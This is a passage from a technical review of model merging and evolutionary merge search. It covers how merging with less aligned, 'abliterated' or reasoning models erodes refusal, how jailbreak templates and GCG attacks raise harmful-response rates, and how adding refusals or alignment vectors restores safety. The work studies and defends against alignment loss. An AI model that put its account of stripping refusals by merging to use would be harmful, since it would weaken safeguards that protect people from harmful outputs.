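| Coding expert | 70.4 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 37.4 |
| Database expert | 65.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
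| Shell expert | 66.3 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Fine-tuned on all three datasets | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Plain average of the experts | 72.9 | 24.7 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| Merge tuned by CMA-ES | 69.3 | 41.2 | 30.2 | 46.9 |
| Merge tuned by NSGA-II | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.0 | 41.6 | 38.5 | 53.7 |

CycleQD clearly beats fine-tuning on all the data, but it uses about twice the computation (410 GPU hours against 200, not counting the training of the experts). Its lead over NSGA-II, an older evolutionary algorithm that optimizes several objectives at once, is much less certain. NSGA-II comes within 0.8 points on average, and the table of results has no error bars. The coding test used half of a set of 399 problems, so the gap of 0.5 points there is a single problem.

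Kuroki and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. Three separate searches, each with a fixed quality measure, averaged 47.6 after merging, and rotating the quality measure raised this to 49.4. Mutating with ordinary random noise lowered the average to 48.5, while mutating along the singular directions raised it to 51.7. Favouring stronger parents added the last 0.7 points. They argue that mutation matters because merges without it stay between the experts. This is true of the weights, but a merged model can still score higher than every expert. The plain average of the experts' weights solved 42.6% of the shell tasks, while the best expert solved 30.4%.

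CycleQD's model got worse at some abilities that the search did not score. It scored 12% below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 5% below it on general knowledge and reasoning. The coding expert's score on general knowledge and reasoning fell much further, by 43%.

### Shared rewards and choice of mates in M2N2

Someone has to choose a grid's axes, and a bad choice wastes space. When Abrantes and colleagues ran MAP-Elites on the digit task, they sorted networks by accuracy on odd and on even digits, so some cells were always set aside for networks that were bad at both. Their own method, M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches), keeps a small archive without a grid, and a new child enters if it outperforms the worst member.

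M2N2 also drops the fixed layer groups used in earlier merging searches. For each merge, it picks a random split point in the list of weights and a random mixing share. If the share is 80%, the child is 80% parent A and 20% parent B before the split, and the reverse after it. M2N2 blends the weights with spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. If the first child's split is 40% of the way through the weights and M2N2 then merges that child with A at a split of 70%, the grandchild has three segments with different blends. Further merges can add more boundaries.

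To keep the archive varied, M2N2 makes models compete for a limited reward on each training example, an approach known as fitness sharing. The fitness of model i is

f_i = Σ_j c_j · s_ij / (z_j + ε)

where s_ij is the model's score on example j, z_j is the sum of all the archive's scores on that example, c_j is the reward available, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If answers are simply right or wrong, c_j is 1, and the models that solve an example split one point equally.

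For example, an archive might hold two models that are tested on three items. Model A solves items 1 and 2, and model B solves items 2 and 3. The table compares this archive with one that holds two copies of A.

| Archive | Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Items solved | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A and B | B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
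| A and a copy | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A and a copy | copy of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Every model solves two items, so B and the copy have the same ordinary accuracy. Under the shared reward, B earns 1.5 points and the copy earns 1. A specialist that solved only item 3 would also earn 1 point alongside A, despite solving half as many items as the copy.

M2N2 chooses the first parent by its shared reward and the second by an attraction score, which adds up the examples on which the candidate beats the first parent:

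g(A, B) = Σ_j c_j / (z_j + ε) · max(s_Bj − s_Aj, 0)

With A as the first parent, B has an attraction score of 1, which comes entirely from item 3, and the copy scores 0. Dividing by z_j gives more weight to skills that are rare in the archive.

In the language-model experiment, Abrantes and colleagues merged a version of WizardMath with AgentEvol, a model trained to act in interactive environments. Both have seven billion parameters and derive from Llama 2. They measured fitness on 1,319 GSM8K training problems and 100 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and gave each method 1,000 evaluations. The table shows scores on separate test tasks, averaged over three runs for the merged models.

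| Model or method | GSM8K | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

Sakana AI's announcement of the paper, *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, says the merged model excels at both tasks. That is fair for shopping, but the model lost nearly half of WizardMath's score in mathematics. Abrantes and colleagues call both attraction and split points crucial. Removing split points lowered the score by 2.3 points, but removing attraction lowered it by less than half a point, which is smaller than the variation between runs. The plain genetic algorithm ended with an archive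 of near-identical models, as it had on the digits, yet it finished only 3.4 points behind M2N2.

In a third experiment, Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators using only Japanese captions, and the result still understood English, an ability outside the fitness score. They take this as evidence that merging resists forgetting. However, three of the four parents had trained mainly on English, so the test shows little about whether merging preserves a behaviour that only one parent has.

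### What diversity means for refusal

The CycleQD and M2N2 experiments did not test how models respond to harmful requests. CycleQD's experts all derive from a chat model, so their shared base already had refusal training. The same is true of M2N2's parents only if both derive from the chat version of Llama 2 rather than the raw pre-trained version.

Split points could make refusal rates vary more, because a child can take most of its later layers from one parent. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) similarly warns that its merged models may lose some of the aligned parent's safety behaviour, because they take their higher layers from a base model.

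An archive holds many models whose refusal rates may differ, and a model can take over a CycleQD cell by coding slightly better even if it refuses far fewer harmful requests. But if the best coder fails a safety test, a neighbouring cell may hold a model that codes nearly as well and passes. Testing a different model in each of CycleQD's 675 cells on 200 harmful requests would take 135,000 replies, far fewer than the million or more answers generated in the search for EvoLLM-JP. CycleQD creates its final merged model after the search, so that model was never in an archive and would need its own test.

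The risk grows if a developer deploys several models together. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a successor to CycleQD that evolves models alongside the tasks that test them. It selects a group of models by coverage, the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly. Coverage is a misleading guide to safety because one compliant model may be enough to cause harm. If eight models each refused 95% of harmful requests independently, all eight would refuse only 66% of the time. Real models' failures overlap, so all eight would probably refuse more often than that.

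AC/DC checks each new model before accepting it. A second language model reads the new model's answers to three random tasks, and AC/DC discards the new model if the answers are gibberish. This step could also include a refusal test.

If refusal rate were an axis of the grid, MAP-Elites would keep the best coder among the models that refuse least, which a gate would reject, because it fills every cell it can. CycleQD would also use refusal rate as the quality measure in one generation out of four, which would push it up. But the low-refusal models would remain available as parents unless a minimum refusal rate excluded them.

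No published archive of this kind for merged language models appears to use safety as a dimension. Kuroki and colleagues mention Rainbow Teaming, which applies quality diversity to safety, but it evolves attack prompts rather than models. *MoMHa* (2026) searches for trade-offs between accuracy, safety and token use, but it keeps the model fixed and varies the harness, which is the prompts and rules around the model. Feng and colleagues did evolve weights for safety. Their only fitness measure was a score on RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether models continue text in a toxic way. The test score rose from 0.860 for the best starting expert to 0.956. They optimized mathematics in a separate run, so the result doesn't show whether one model can improve on both safety and mathematics.

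*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. They trained one add-on to Llama 2 for helpfulness and another for safety, then evolved a population of 20 small networks that set the mix of the two at each layer for each prompt. Selection favoured networks that extended the range of available trade-offs, and the user picks one afterwards.

Kong and colleagues illustrate this choice with a request to explain how to hack a computer network. On scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better, the safest setting scored 0.79 for safety and 0.30 for helpfulness, and produced a bare refusal. The balanced setting scored 0.74 and 0.65, and produced a refusal that pointed to legitimate security resources. The most helpful setting scored 0.18 and 0.91, and began to give operational advice. In this example, safety fell by only 0.05 from the safest setting to the balanced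 one, but by 0.56 from the balanced setting to the most helpful one.

Kong and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has the experts and the evolved networks can select the least safe setting without retraining. They also warn that the scores come from imperfect reward models and may not hold for adversarial prompts. In their view, no mixture can be safer than its experts allow. CycleQD's shell results suggest that a merge can sometimes outscore every parent, but a developer would need to measure such a gain in safety before relying on it.

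## Merging an unaligned model into aligned ones

Sakana AI's merging experiments did not show what a merged model inherits when one parent refuses harmful requests and the other often answers them. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, which they describe as the first evaluation of alignment in merged models. The merged model usually inherited some of the less safe parent's behaviour. When an evolutionary search chose the merging recipe by scoring only domain knowledge, some merged models were less safe than either parent. Adding refusals to the fitness score recovered most of the lost safety for one pair of parents and about half for another.

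### The parents and the tests

Each merge combined a general chat model with specialists of the same architecture. One paired Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH2-7B, a specialist in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and another paired Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-8B. A further experiment added WizardMath to the Mistral pair.

Hammoud and colleagues used the chat model as the base and computed each specialist's task vector relative to it. This choice helps to explain how a child can lose refusals. Suppose developers trained a specialist from the raw pre-trained model, without any refusal examples. Its task vector is then

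τ = (θ_specialist − θ_raw) − (θ_chat − θ_raw)

Adding λτ to the chat model therefore adds a fraction λ of the specialist's training and removes the same fraction of the chat training, including the refusal training.

Hammoud and colleagues merged the models with TIES, DARE followed by TIES, and SLERP, the spherical interpolation that M2N2 also uses. For each method, they ran a grid search over a fixed list of settings and reported the merge with the best domain accuracy. They also ran Sakana AI's search with CMA-ES, and LM-Cocktail, which calculates the mixing weights from each parent's performance on a few examples.

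The safety test gave every model 1,733 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails test set. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and the alignment score is the percentage of safe replies. The STEM test used subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The biology test combined three sets of medical questions with six MMLU subjects.

### Putting refusals into the objective

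Hammoud and colleagues treat safety as one more skill for the merge to preserve. Their remedy builds two sets of questions and answers, then uses both to choose the recipe:

1. An uncensored model, Dolphin 2.9, writes harmful questions on 14 topics, from animal abuse to terrorism.
2. Every parent answers each question, and Llama Guard 2 identifies the refusals. One refusal, drawn at random, becomes the target answer. If no parent refuses, the pipeline discards the question.
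3. Each specialist writes questions in its own field after seeing three examples, and then answers them.
4. The search scores each candidate merge by how much probability it gives to the target answers in both sets.

The fitness is

L_merge = L_safety + α·L_expert

where each L is the negative of the average cross-entropy loss, so higher is better. Hammoud and colleagues used 1,000 examples in each set and α = 0.3, which gives the refusals more than three times the weight of the domain answers. Each search ran for 100 steps and took about 45 minutes on four A100 graphics cards.

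LM-Cocktail uses the same data but, instead of searching, gives each model a share of the merge proportional to exp(−loss). In a hypothetical example, a chat model has an average loss of 1.5 on the domain questions and a specialist has 1.0, so the specialist gets 62% of the merge. If adding refusals to the data changes the chat model's average loss to 1.0 and the specialist's to 1.75, the specialist's share falls to 32%.

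### What the search lost and recovered

The table shows the percentage of safe replies and the task accuracy that Hammoud and colleagues report for both pairs. "Domain" means that they used only domain data to choose the settings, and "domain + refusals" means that they used both sets.

| Model or merge | Settings chosen by | STEM pair, safe | STEM accuracy | Biology pair, safe | Biology accuracy |
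|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat parent (Mistral / Llama 3) | – | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist (MAmmoTH2 / OpenBioLLM) | – | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| TIES | grid search | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES | evolution, domain | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| TIES | evolution, domain + refusals | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| DARE-TIES | grid search | 72.9 | 53.3 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| DARE-TIES | evolution, domain | 60.6 | 51.7 | 80.1 | 73.8 |
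| DARE-TIES | evolution, domain + refusals | 78.3 | 54.0 | 96.1 | 73.8 |
| SLERP | grid search | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |
| SLERP | evolution, domain | 71.9 | 52.9 | 86.0 | 74.2 |
| SLERP | evolution, domain + refusals | 77.6 | 54.0 | 90.7 | 74.2 |
| LM-Cocktail | formula, domain | 72.5 | 53.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 |
| LM-Cocktail | formula, domain + refusals | 74.4 | 53.2 | 94.1 | 74.0 |

In the STEM pair, the domain-only search with TIES or DARE-TIES produced a merged model less safe than MAmmoTH2, the less safe parent. The drop was larger with three parents. The least safe parent gave 65.0% safe replies, while the evolved merges gave 49.1% and 48.3%.

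STEM accuracy also fell below the specialist's 53.1%, so these searches were not trading safety for knowledge. The fitness score was apparently a poor proxy for the benchmark. Hammoud and colleagues tested this on the biology pair by replacing the generated questions with real ones from the benchmarks' validation sets. The model from the domain-only TIES search then gave 89.7% safe replies instead of 79.8%, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 73.2% to 73.8%. The advantage of including refusals shrank from 16.2 points to 6.5. Much of the original safety loss therefore came from the quality of the domain data, and the rest from leaving out refusals.

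The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is too strong for the two-parent results. The biology merge chosen by grid search with TIES gave 89.3% safe replies, much closer to Llama's 97.9% than to OpenBioLLM's 48.3%. The subtitle better fits a public merge that Hammoud and colleagues tested, which users had downloaded more than 3,000 times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Its seven parents scored between 61.8% and 93.0%, but the merge scored 53.0%. Even there, three of the parents scored around 62%. *AlignMerge* (2025) cites the paper as showing misaligned merges "even when each component model is individually safe", but every merge in the cited paper had at least one clearly less safe parent, so it leaves open whether safe parents can produce an unsafe child.

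Adding refusals to the TIES search raised the share of safe replies by about 16 percentage points in both pairs. This closed about 90% of the gap to Llama but only 55% of the gap to Mistral. With three parents, the merged models gave safe replies 76.6% of the time with TIES and 81.1% with DARE-TIES.

Accuracy fell little, if at all. Compared with the domain-only search, biology accuracy rose by 0.4 points with TIES and did not change with DARE-TIES or SLERP. Compared with the grid search, it fell by 0.5 points with TIES. A longer search shifted the balance further towards safety. After 200 steps instead of 100, the biology merge gave 97.3% safe replies, but its accuracy fell from 73.6% to 72.2%. Giving more weight to the domain data did not help. At α = 1, safety fell to 88.9% and accuracy was only 73.4%.

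### Why a safe and capable recipe has to exist

A fitness function can only rank the models that the recipe can produce. Let S(r) be the safety of recipe r and A(r) its accuracy, and suppose a developer requires at least s and a. The search can succeed only if some r satisfies both

S(r) ≥ s and A(r) ≥ a

If none does, changing the weight on safety only selects a different compromise.

Suppose a specialist's full task vector raises accuracy from 50% to 54%, while a quarter of the vector raises it to 53% and barely reduces safety. A search that scores only accuracy might still choose the full vector for the last point, and adding a safety term to the score would move it back to a quarter. But if accuracy improves only after most of the refusals are lost, no mixing weight can keep both the refusals and the accuracy gain.

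The biology pair resembles the favourable case. Hammoud and colleagues report that accuracy stayed competitive even when they set α to zero and optimized only for refusals. The STEM pair is less clear. Giving the specialist no weight returns Mistral, which has 91.5% safe replies but only 49.6% accuracy. When the search included refusals, all three merging methods produced models with about 78% safe replies, possibly because no safer recipe was equally capable or because the search did not find one.

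The remedy also needs at least one parent that refuses reliably. Without one, the pipeline can collect few refusals, and the recipe has little refusal training to preserve. *Merge and Guide* (2025) argues that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so it is difficult for one merged model to achieve both fully.

### How much the 2024 experiment can support

The experiment covers five parent models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, and the one public merge. With 1,733 prompts, the standard error of a safety score is about one percentage point, so the 11-point drop between the grid search and the domain-only TIES search is too large to be sampling error. Variation between searches is harder to judge because the paper does not report repeated runs. When Hammoud and colleagues varied the number of training examples, 200 gave 95.6% safe replies, 500 gave 93.0% and 1,000 gave 96.0%.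 This uneven pattern suggests that scores can vary by a few points from one search to another, which is more than the gain from adding refusals to LM-Cocktail.

Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals used in the search and judged the final models, so the search may have partly optimized for this classifier's judgments. The paper counts every safe reply as a refusal, even an evasive or incoherent one. It does not measure over-refusal, and its prompts are plain requests rather than attempts to get around a refusal.

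### Later merges with uncensored models

The closest later replication, *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), used a wider grid of 120 merges, built from three chat models, two donors for each, four merging methods and five values of λ. One donor was a benign mathematics model. The other was "abliterated", meaning its weights had been edited to remove refusal. A reply to one of the 400 harmful requests counted as harmful only if both Llama Guard 3 and the classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark flagged it.

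Merging in the uncensored donor raised the harmful-response rate in proportion to the donor's weight, λ, or somewhat less. The rate rose from 20% to 46% at λ = 0.6 and 61% at λ = 1 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17% to 31% and 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. The intermediate values are more informative about merging, because task arithmetic with a single donor reproduces that donor at λ = 1. The choice of method made little difference, with results from the four methods differing by at most 3.5 points at the same λ.

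The mathematics donor did not make Qwen or Llama less safe, and the apparent improvement in their scores came largely from how the judges treated copyright requests. But Mistral-7B-v0.3 already gave harmful responses to 48% of requests, and merging it with either donor raised the rate to between 51% and 65%. Merging can therefore further weaken a model's already weak refusals, even when the donor has a harmless purpose.

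Ma and colleagues also merged other donors into Qwen. A model that its developers had uncensored by further training rather than abliteration raised the harmful-response rate to 47%, and a general instruction-following model raised it to 28%. One donor labeled as abliterated still refused about as often as Qwen, and merging it did no measurable damage, which suggests that testing a donor is more useful than relying on its label.

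Attacks also revealed a large difference between the chat models that plain harmful requests did not. GCG uses a model's gradients to find a string of text that makes the model comply. On 50 requests, it raised the harmful-response rate of a mathematics merge of Qwen from 10% to 28%, and that of the corresponding Llama merge from 6% to 12%. With a set of public jailbreak templates, which are prompts written to get around refusals, the rates were 66% to 76% for the Qwen merges and 22% to 24% for the Llama merges.

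Merging does not necessarily cause this weakness. A merge of Gemma-2-9B gave harmful responses to 2% of plain requests and 60% of requests placed in the templates, but the rate with the templates was already 64% before merging. A model that refuses plain requests can therefore still comply under attack. Hammoud and colleagues' remedy rewards refusals of plain questions, and they did not test whether the recovered refusals withstand attacks. Song and Zheng recommend testing merged models with attacks, because combining parameters may create new vulnerabilities.

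### Reasoning models as the less safe parent

Developers now often want to merge in a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before answering. Such a model can be the weakly aligned parent. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, and noted that R1 had not undergone extensive safety training.

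In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged a smaller model from the R1 series with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned for safety. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (AIME 2024), and two harm scores, where lower is safer.

| Model or merge | GSM8K, % | AIME 2024, % | HarmBench | Safety-Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
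| Safety-tuned parent | 69.4 | 13.3 | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| Reasoning parent | 87.2 | 60.0 | 0.46 | 1.91 |
| Weighted average | 50.4 | 0.0 | 0.31 | 2.08 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.2 | 6.7 | 0.40 | 2.31 |
| LED-Merging | 72.5 | 10.0 | 0.36 | 2.41 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 6.7 | 0.02 | 1.95 |
| DARE | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.54 |
| ReasonAny | 86.3 | 33.3 | 0.08 | 1.19 |

Models merged by averaging and task arithmetic lost much of the safety training and scored below both parents in mathematics. They were also less safe than either parent on the Safety-Tuned benchmark, as was the model made with LED-Merging, a method designed to protect safety. The TIES and DARE models appeared very safe on HarmBench, but Yang and colleagues mark their output as collapsed. A search that used only HarmBench scores would have selected the DARE model despite its collapsed output.

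ReasonAny chooses which changes to keep, weight by weight. It measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight, on safety data and on reasoning data. It keeps the safety parent's changes where sensitivity on safety data is high and the reasoning parent's changes where sensitivity on reasoning data is low. If both rules select the same weight, it keeps neither change. Yang and colleagues chose low-sensitivity changes for reasoning because adding only the least sensitive 10% of them gave Qwen2.5-7B 83% on GSM8K, while adding the most sensitive ones made its performance collapse.

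The result supports the point about recipe spaces. Selecting individual weights produced a model that matched the safety parent on HarmBench and nearly matched the reasoning parent on GSM8K, which none of the simpler merges did. But the other methods used recommended settings, and a thorough search might have improved their results. ReasonAny lost almost half of the reasoning parent's score on AIME.

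### Refusal that survives a merge

Refusal can also dominate in a merge, even when one parent hardly ever refuses. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a chat model with one billion parameters. One learned to refuse jailbreak attempts and refused 88.0% of them. The other learned to grade medical prompts by how harmful they were. It graded 77.0% correctly and refused only 0.8% of the jailbreak attempts. When the two were merged in equal proportions by four methods, the resulting models refused between 81.1% and 85.3% of the jailbreak attempts but graded at most 12.9% of the medical prompts correctly.

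Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the task vectors. The refusal vector was four to five times larger than the grading vector in every layer, and the directions of the two were almost unrelated. They had trained the refusal model on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on 9,000. When they cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, the merges refused only 29.2% to 69.2% of the jailbreak attempts, but grading still failed in most of them. The refusal model trained on less data was also weaker on its own, refusing 77.0% of attempts, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of vector size.

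The surviving refusals were also indiscriminate. The original merges declined between 19% and 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the unmodified Gemma.

### A second search with safety in the fitness

Merging can also make a specialized model safer, as *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) proposes. In *The Forgotten Shield*, Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with CMA-ES for medical models that read both images and text. They created a safety vector by subtracting a deliberately unaligned copy of the base model from the base model, then removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the medical task vector. They used CMA-ES to set how much of each vector to add, with a weighted sum of medical accuracy and safety as the fitness. Unlike Hammoud and colleagues' search, theirs had a separate setting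 for adding safety.

For the medical model Lingshu-7B, the best recipe raised the share of safe replies on HarmBench from 47.5% to 90.5%. The share rose from 23.8% to 96.8% on an attack that hides the harmful request in an image of text. Accuracy fell from 63.5% to 62.2% on a US medical licensing test and from 67.4% to 66.3% on questions about radiology images.

These results come from a recipe with only two settings. When Zhao and colleagues gave every layer its own pair of settings, the model replied safely to all the direct HarmBench requests, but its accuracy on the radiology questions fell to 58.1%. Three random recipes averaged 63% safety on HarmBench, with a standard deviation of 31 points, and 44% accuracy on a Chinese medical exam, where the evolved two-setting recipe scored 75%. The comparison tables give no over-refusal rate, so it is unclear how much of the safety gain came from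 refusing more requests of every kind.

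## Merging used to restore or keep safety training

Merging can also strengthen refusal if it gives enough weight to a well-aligned model. Developers need this repair because fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that underwent full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples gave harmful responses to more than 52% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, even when the examples were picked for low gradient conflict.

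### Averaging a fine-tuned model with its aligned origin

The simplest repair mixes the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it started from:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)·θ_aligned + λ·θ_finetuned

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four tasks and merged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. They used the WildGuard classifier to judge replies to 330 HEx-PHI requests, and it rated 1.2% of the original model's replies as harmful. Task scores run from 0 to 1, and results for the fine-tuned and merged models are averages over three training runs.

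| Task | Score: aligned | Score: fine-tuned | Score: merged | Harmful, %: fine-tuned | Harmful, %: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Medical assistance | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Code generation | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Tool use | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

On the medical task, the merge reversed about 92% of the increase in harmful responses and kept all of the gain in task score. But that score only measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so it could miss a loss of medical accuracy.

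Farn and colleagues chose λ by task performance on a validation set, without using safety data, and the best values were around 0.5 to 0.6. Selecting by task score alone harmed safety less here than in Hammoud and colleagues' searches, probably because every candidate lay on the line between the fine-tuned model and the aligned model it came from. It still did not guarantee safety. On the medical task, a developer who compared only task scores would have picked SLERP or DARE, which scored 0.58, slightly higher than the plain average, but had harmful-response rates of 24.3% and 23.4%.

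The method also worked on two other models, although fine-tuning had harmed them less. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmful-response rate was 5.9% before medical fine-tuning, 9.8% after, and 1.9% after the merge. For Gemma-2B, the rates were 3.0%, 7.0% and 4.6%. All the fine-tuning data were harmless, and Farn and colleagues trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights.

### Adding an alignment vector with MergeAlign

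Some specialists have no aligned origin to return to, because their developers trained them directly from a raw pre-trained model. MergeAlign takes the missing alignment from a chat model with the same base. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, compute one task vector from the specialist and another from the chat model, then add both to the base:

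θ = θ_0 + a·τ_domain + b·τ_align

MergeAlign sets a = b = 1. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, domain training raised it by 0.20 and alignment training lowered it by 0.30. With a = 1, the merged weight is

- 0.50 + 0.20 − 0 × 0.30 = 0.70 at b = 0, which is the specialist;
- 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55 at b = 0.5;
- 0.50 + 0.20 − 1 × 0.30 = 0.40 at b = 1, which is MergeAlign.

Averaging a fine-tuned model with the aligned model it started from fits the same formula if τ_domain is the change from the aligned model. This keeps b at 1 and reduces a to λ, so Farn and colleagues scale down the change from task training, while MergeAlign applies it in full.

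Thakkar and colleagues tested medical and financial specialist models built on Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chat model. The table covers the four combinations of a and b for which they report scores. Accuracy is an average over five benchmarks in each field, and "safe" is the percentage of safe replies to 659 human-written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

| a | b | Model | Medicine, accuracy | Medicine, safe | Finance, accuracy | Finance, safe |
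|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Base | 51.6 | 22.6 | 68.9 | 22.6 |
| 1 | 0 | Specialist | 61.4 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 53.0 |
| 0 | 1 | Chat model | 58.1 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 98.8 |
| 1 | 1 | MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 97.9 |

Raising b from 0 to 1 made the medical specialist almost as safe as the chat model and lowered its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Thakkar and colleagues found that full weights on both vectors gave the best compromise between safety and accuracy, but they did not test values above 1.

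Scores on individual benchmarks changed more than the averages. In finance, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 67.6% on ConvFinQA, a set of questions about company reports, and from 63.6% to 58.2% on named-entity recognition. A rise from 65.6% to 74.3% on a sentiment benchmark offset most of these losses. There was also little specialist knowledge to lose, since the chat model already scored within four points of each specialist.

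MergeAlign produced a safer model than further preference training did. Thakkar and colleagues trained all the medical specialist's weights with ORPO, a method similar to DPO. The resulting model gave 89.6% safe replies on BeaverTails, compared with 99.7% for the MergeAlign model, and its medical accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 61.3%. The merge took three to four minutes on one graphics card. But the comparison is somewhat unequal, because the ORPO run used a subset of 7,000 preference examples, while MergeAlign reused all the alignment training that Meta had put into its chat model. A developer would need a well-aligned chat model from the same base to get this result with so little compute.

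With seven-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 models, the method made a code specialist safer and barely affected its coding, but it made a mathematics specialist less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. Dropping half of each task vector's entries with DARE before the merge improved both results, but not enough for the method to work on mathematics.

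### Separating safety and task weights with LED-Merging

Adding two task vectors causes trouble if both rely on the same weights. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, try to find these weights and keep them out of the merge. The name stands for the method's three steps:

1. **Location.** Run example questions and answers through the base model and each fine-tuned model. Score every weight by |θ·∂L/∂θ|, its value times the slope of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
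2. **Election.** For each task, keep only the weights that rank near the top in both the base model and the fine-tuned model.
3. **Disjoint merging.** Remove any weight that more than one task has elected, then add what is left of each task vector to the base.

If safety elects weights 1, 2 and 3 and mathematics elects 3, 4 and 5, the merged model takes weights 1 and 2 from the safety vector and 4 and 5 from the mathematics vector. Weight 3 keeps its value from the base model, so neither task gets its update. (As printed, the formula for this step removes nothing when there are only two tasks, but the experiments show a large effect with two, so this is presumably a slip in the notation.)

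The next table shows harmful-response rates on HarmBench and accuracy on GSM8K for three pairs of parents.

| Model | Llama-3-8B: harmful, % | Llama-3-8B: GSM8K, % | Mistral-7B: harmful, % | Mistral-7B: GSM8K, % | WizardLM-13B: harmful, % | WizardLM-13B: GSM8K, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat parent | 21.5 | 81.1 | 54.8 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 52.2 |
| Mathematics parent | 42.0 | 79.0 | 46.0 | 75.4 | 45.8 | 64.2 |
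| Task arithmetic | 26.5 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 60.9 | 31.8 | 61.9 |
| LED-Merging | 21.0 | 49.9 | 16.0 | 50.3 | 13.8 | 44.0 |

LED-Merging produced the safest model in each pair, but none of the three merges kept a useful share of the mathematics parent's advantage on GSM8K. The Mistral merge scored no better than its chat parent. The Llama merge scored about 30 points below both parents, so a developer would have been better off using the chat model unchanged. The paper's abstract claims that the method preserves 95% of task performance, but its example is a GSM8K score of 52.4%, about two-thirds of the specialist's 79.0%, from a merge that also included a code model.

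The results for code are better. Merging the Llama chat model with a code specialist reduced the rate of harmful responses from the specialist's 61.3% to 14.8%. The score on the coding benchmark HumanEvalPack fell from 42.7% to 37.8%, but the score on MBPP, another coding benchmark, rose from 33.6% to 47.2%. Model Stock, an existing merging method that does not look for safety weights, did nearly as well, with 17.3% harmful responses and scores of 39.0% on HumanEvalPack and 47.0% on MBPP.

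The disjoint step cut the Mistral merge's rate of harmful responses from 63% to 16%, but it also lowered GSM8K accuracy from 72.9%, close to the mathematics parent's score, to 50.3%. Much of the mathematical gain evidently depended on weights that also mattered for safety, so the method could protect safety only by giving up that gain. Varying the share of weights kept did not solve the problem, as accuracy peaked at 53.7%, with a harmful-response rate above 25%.

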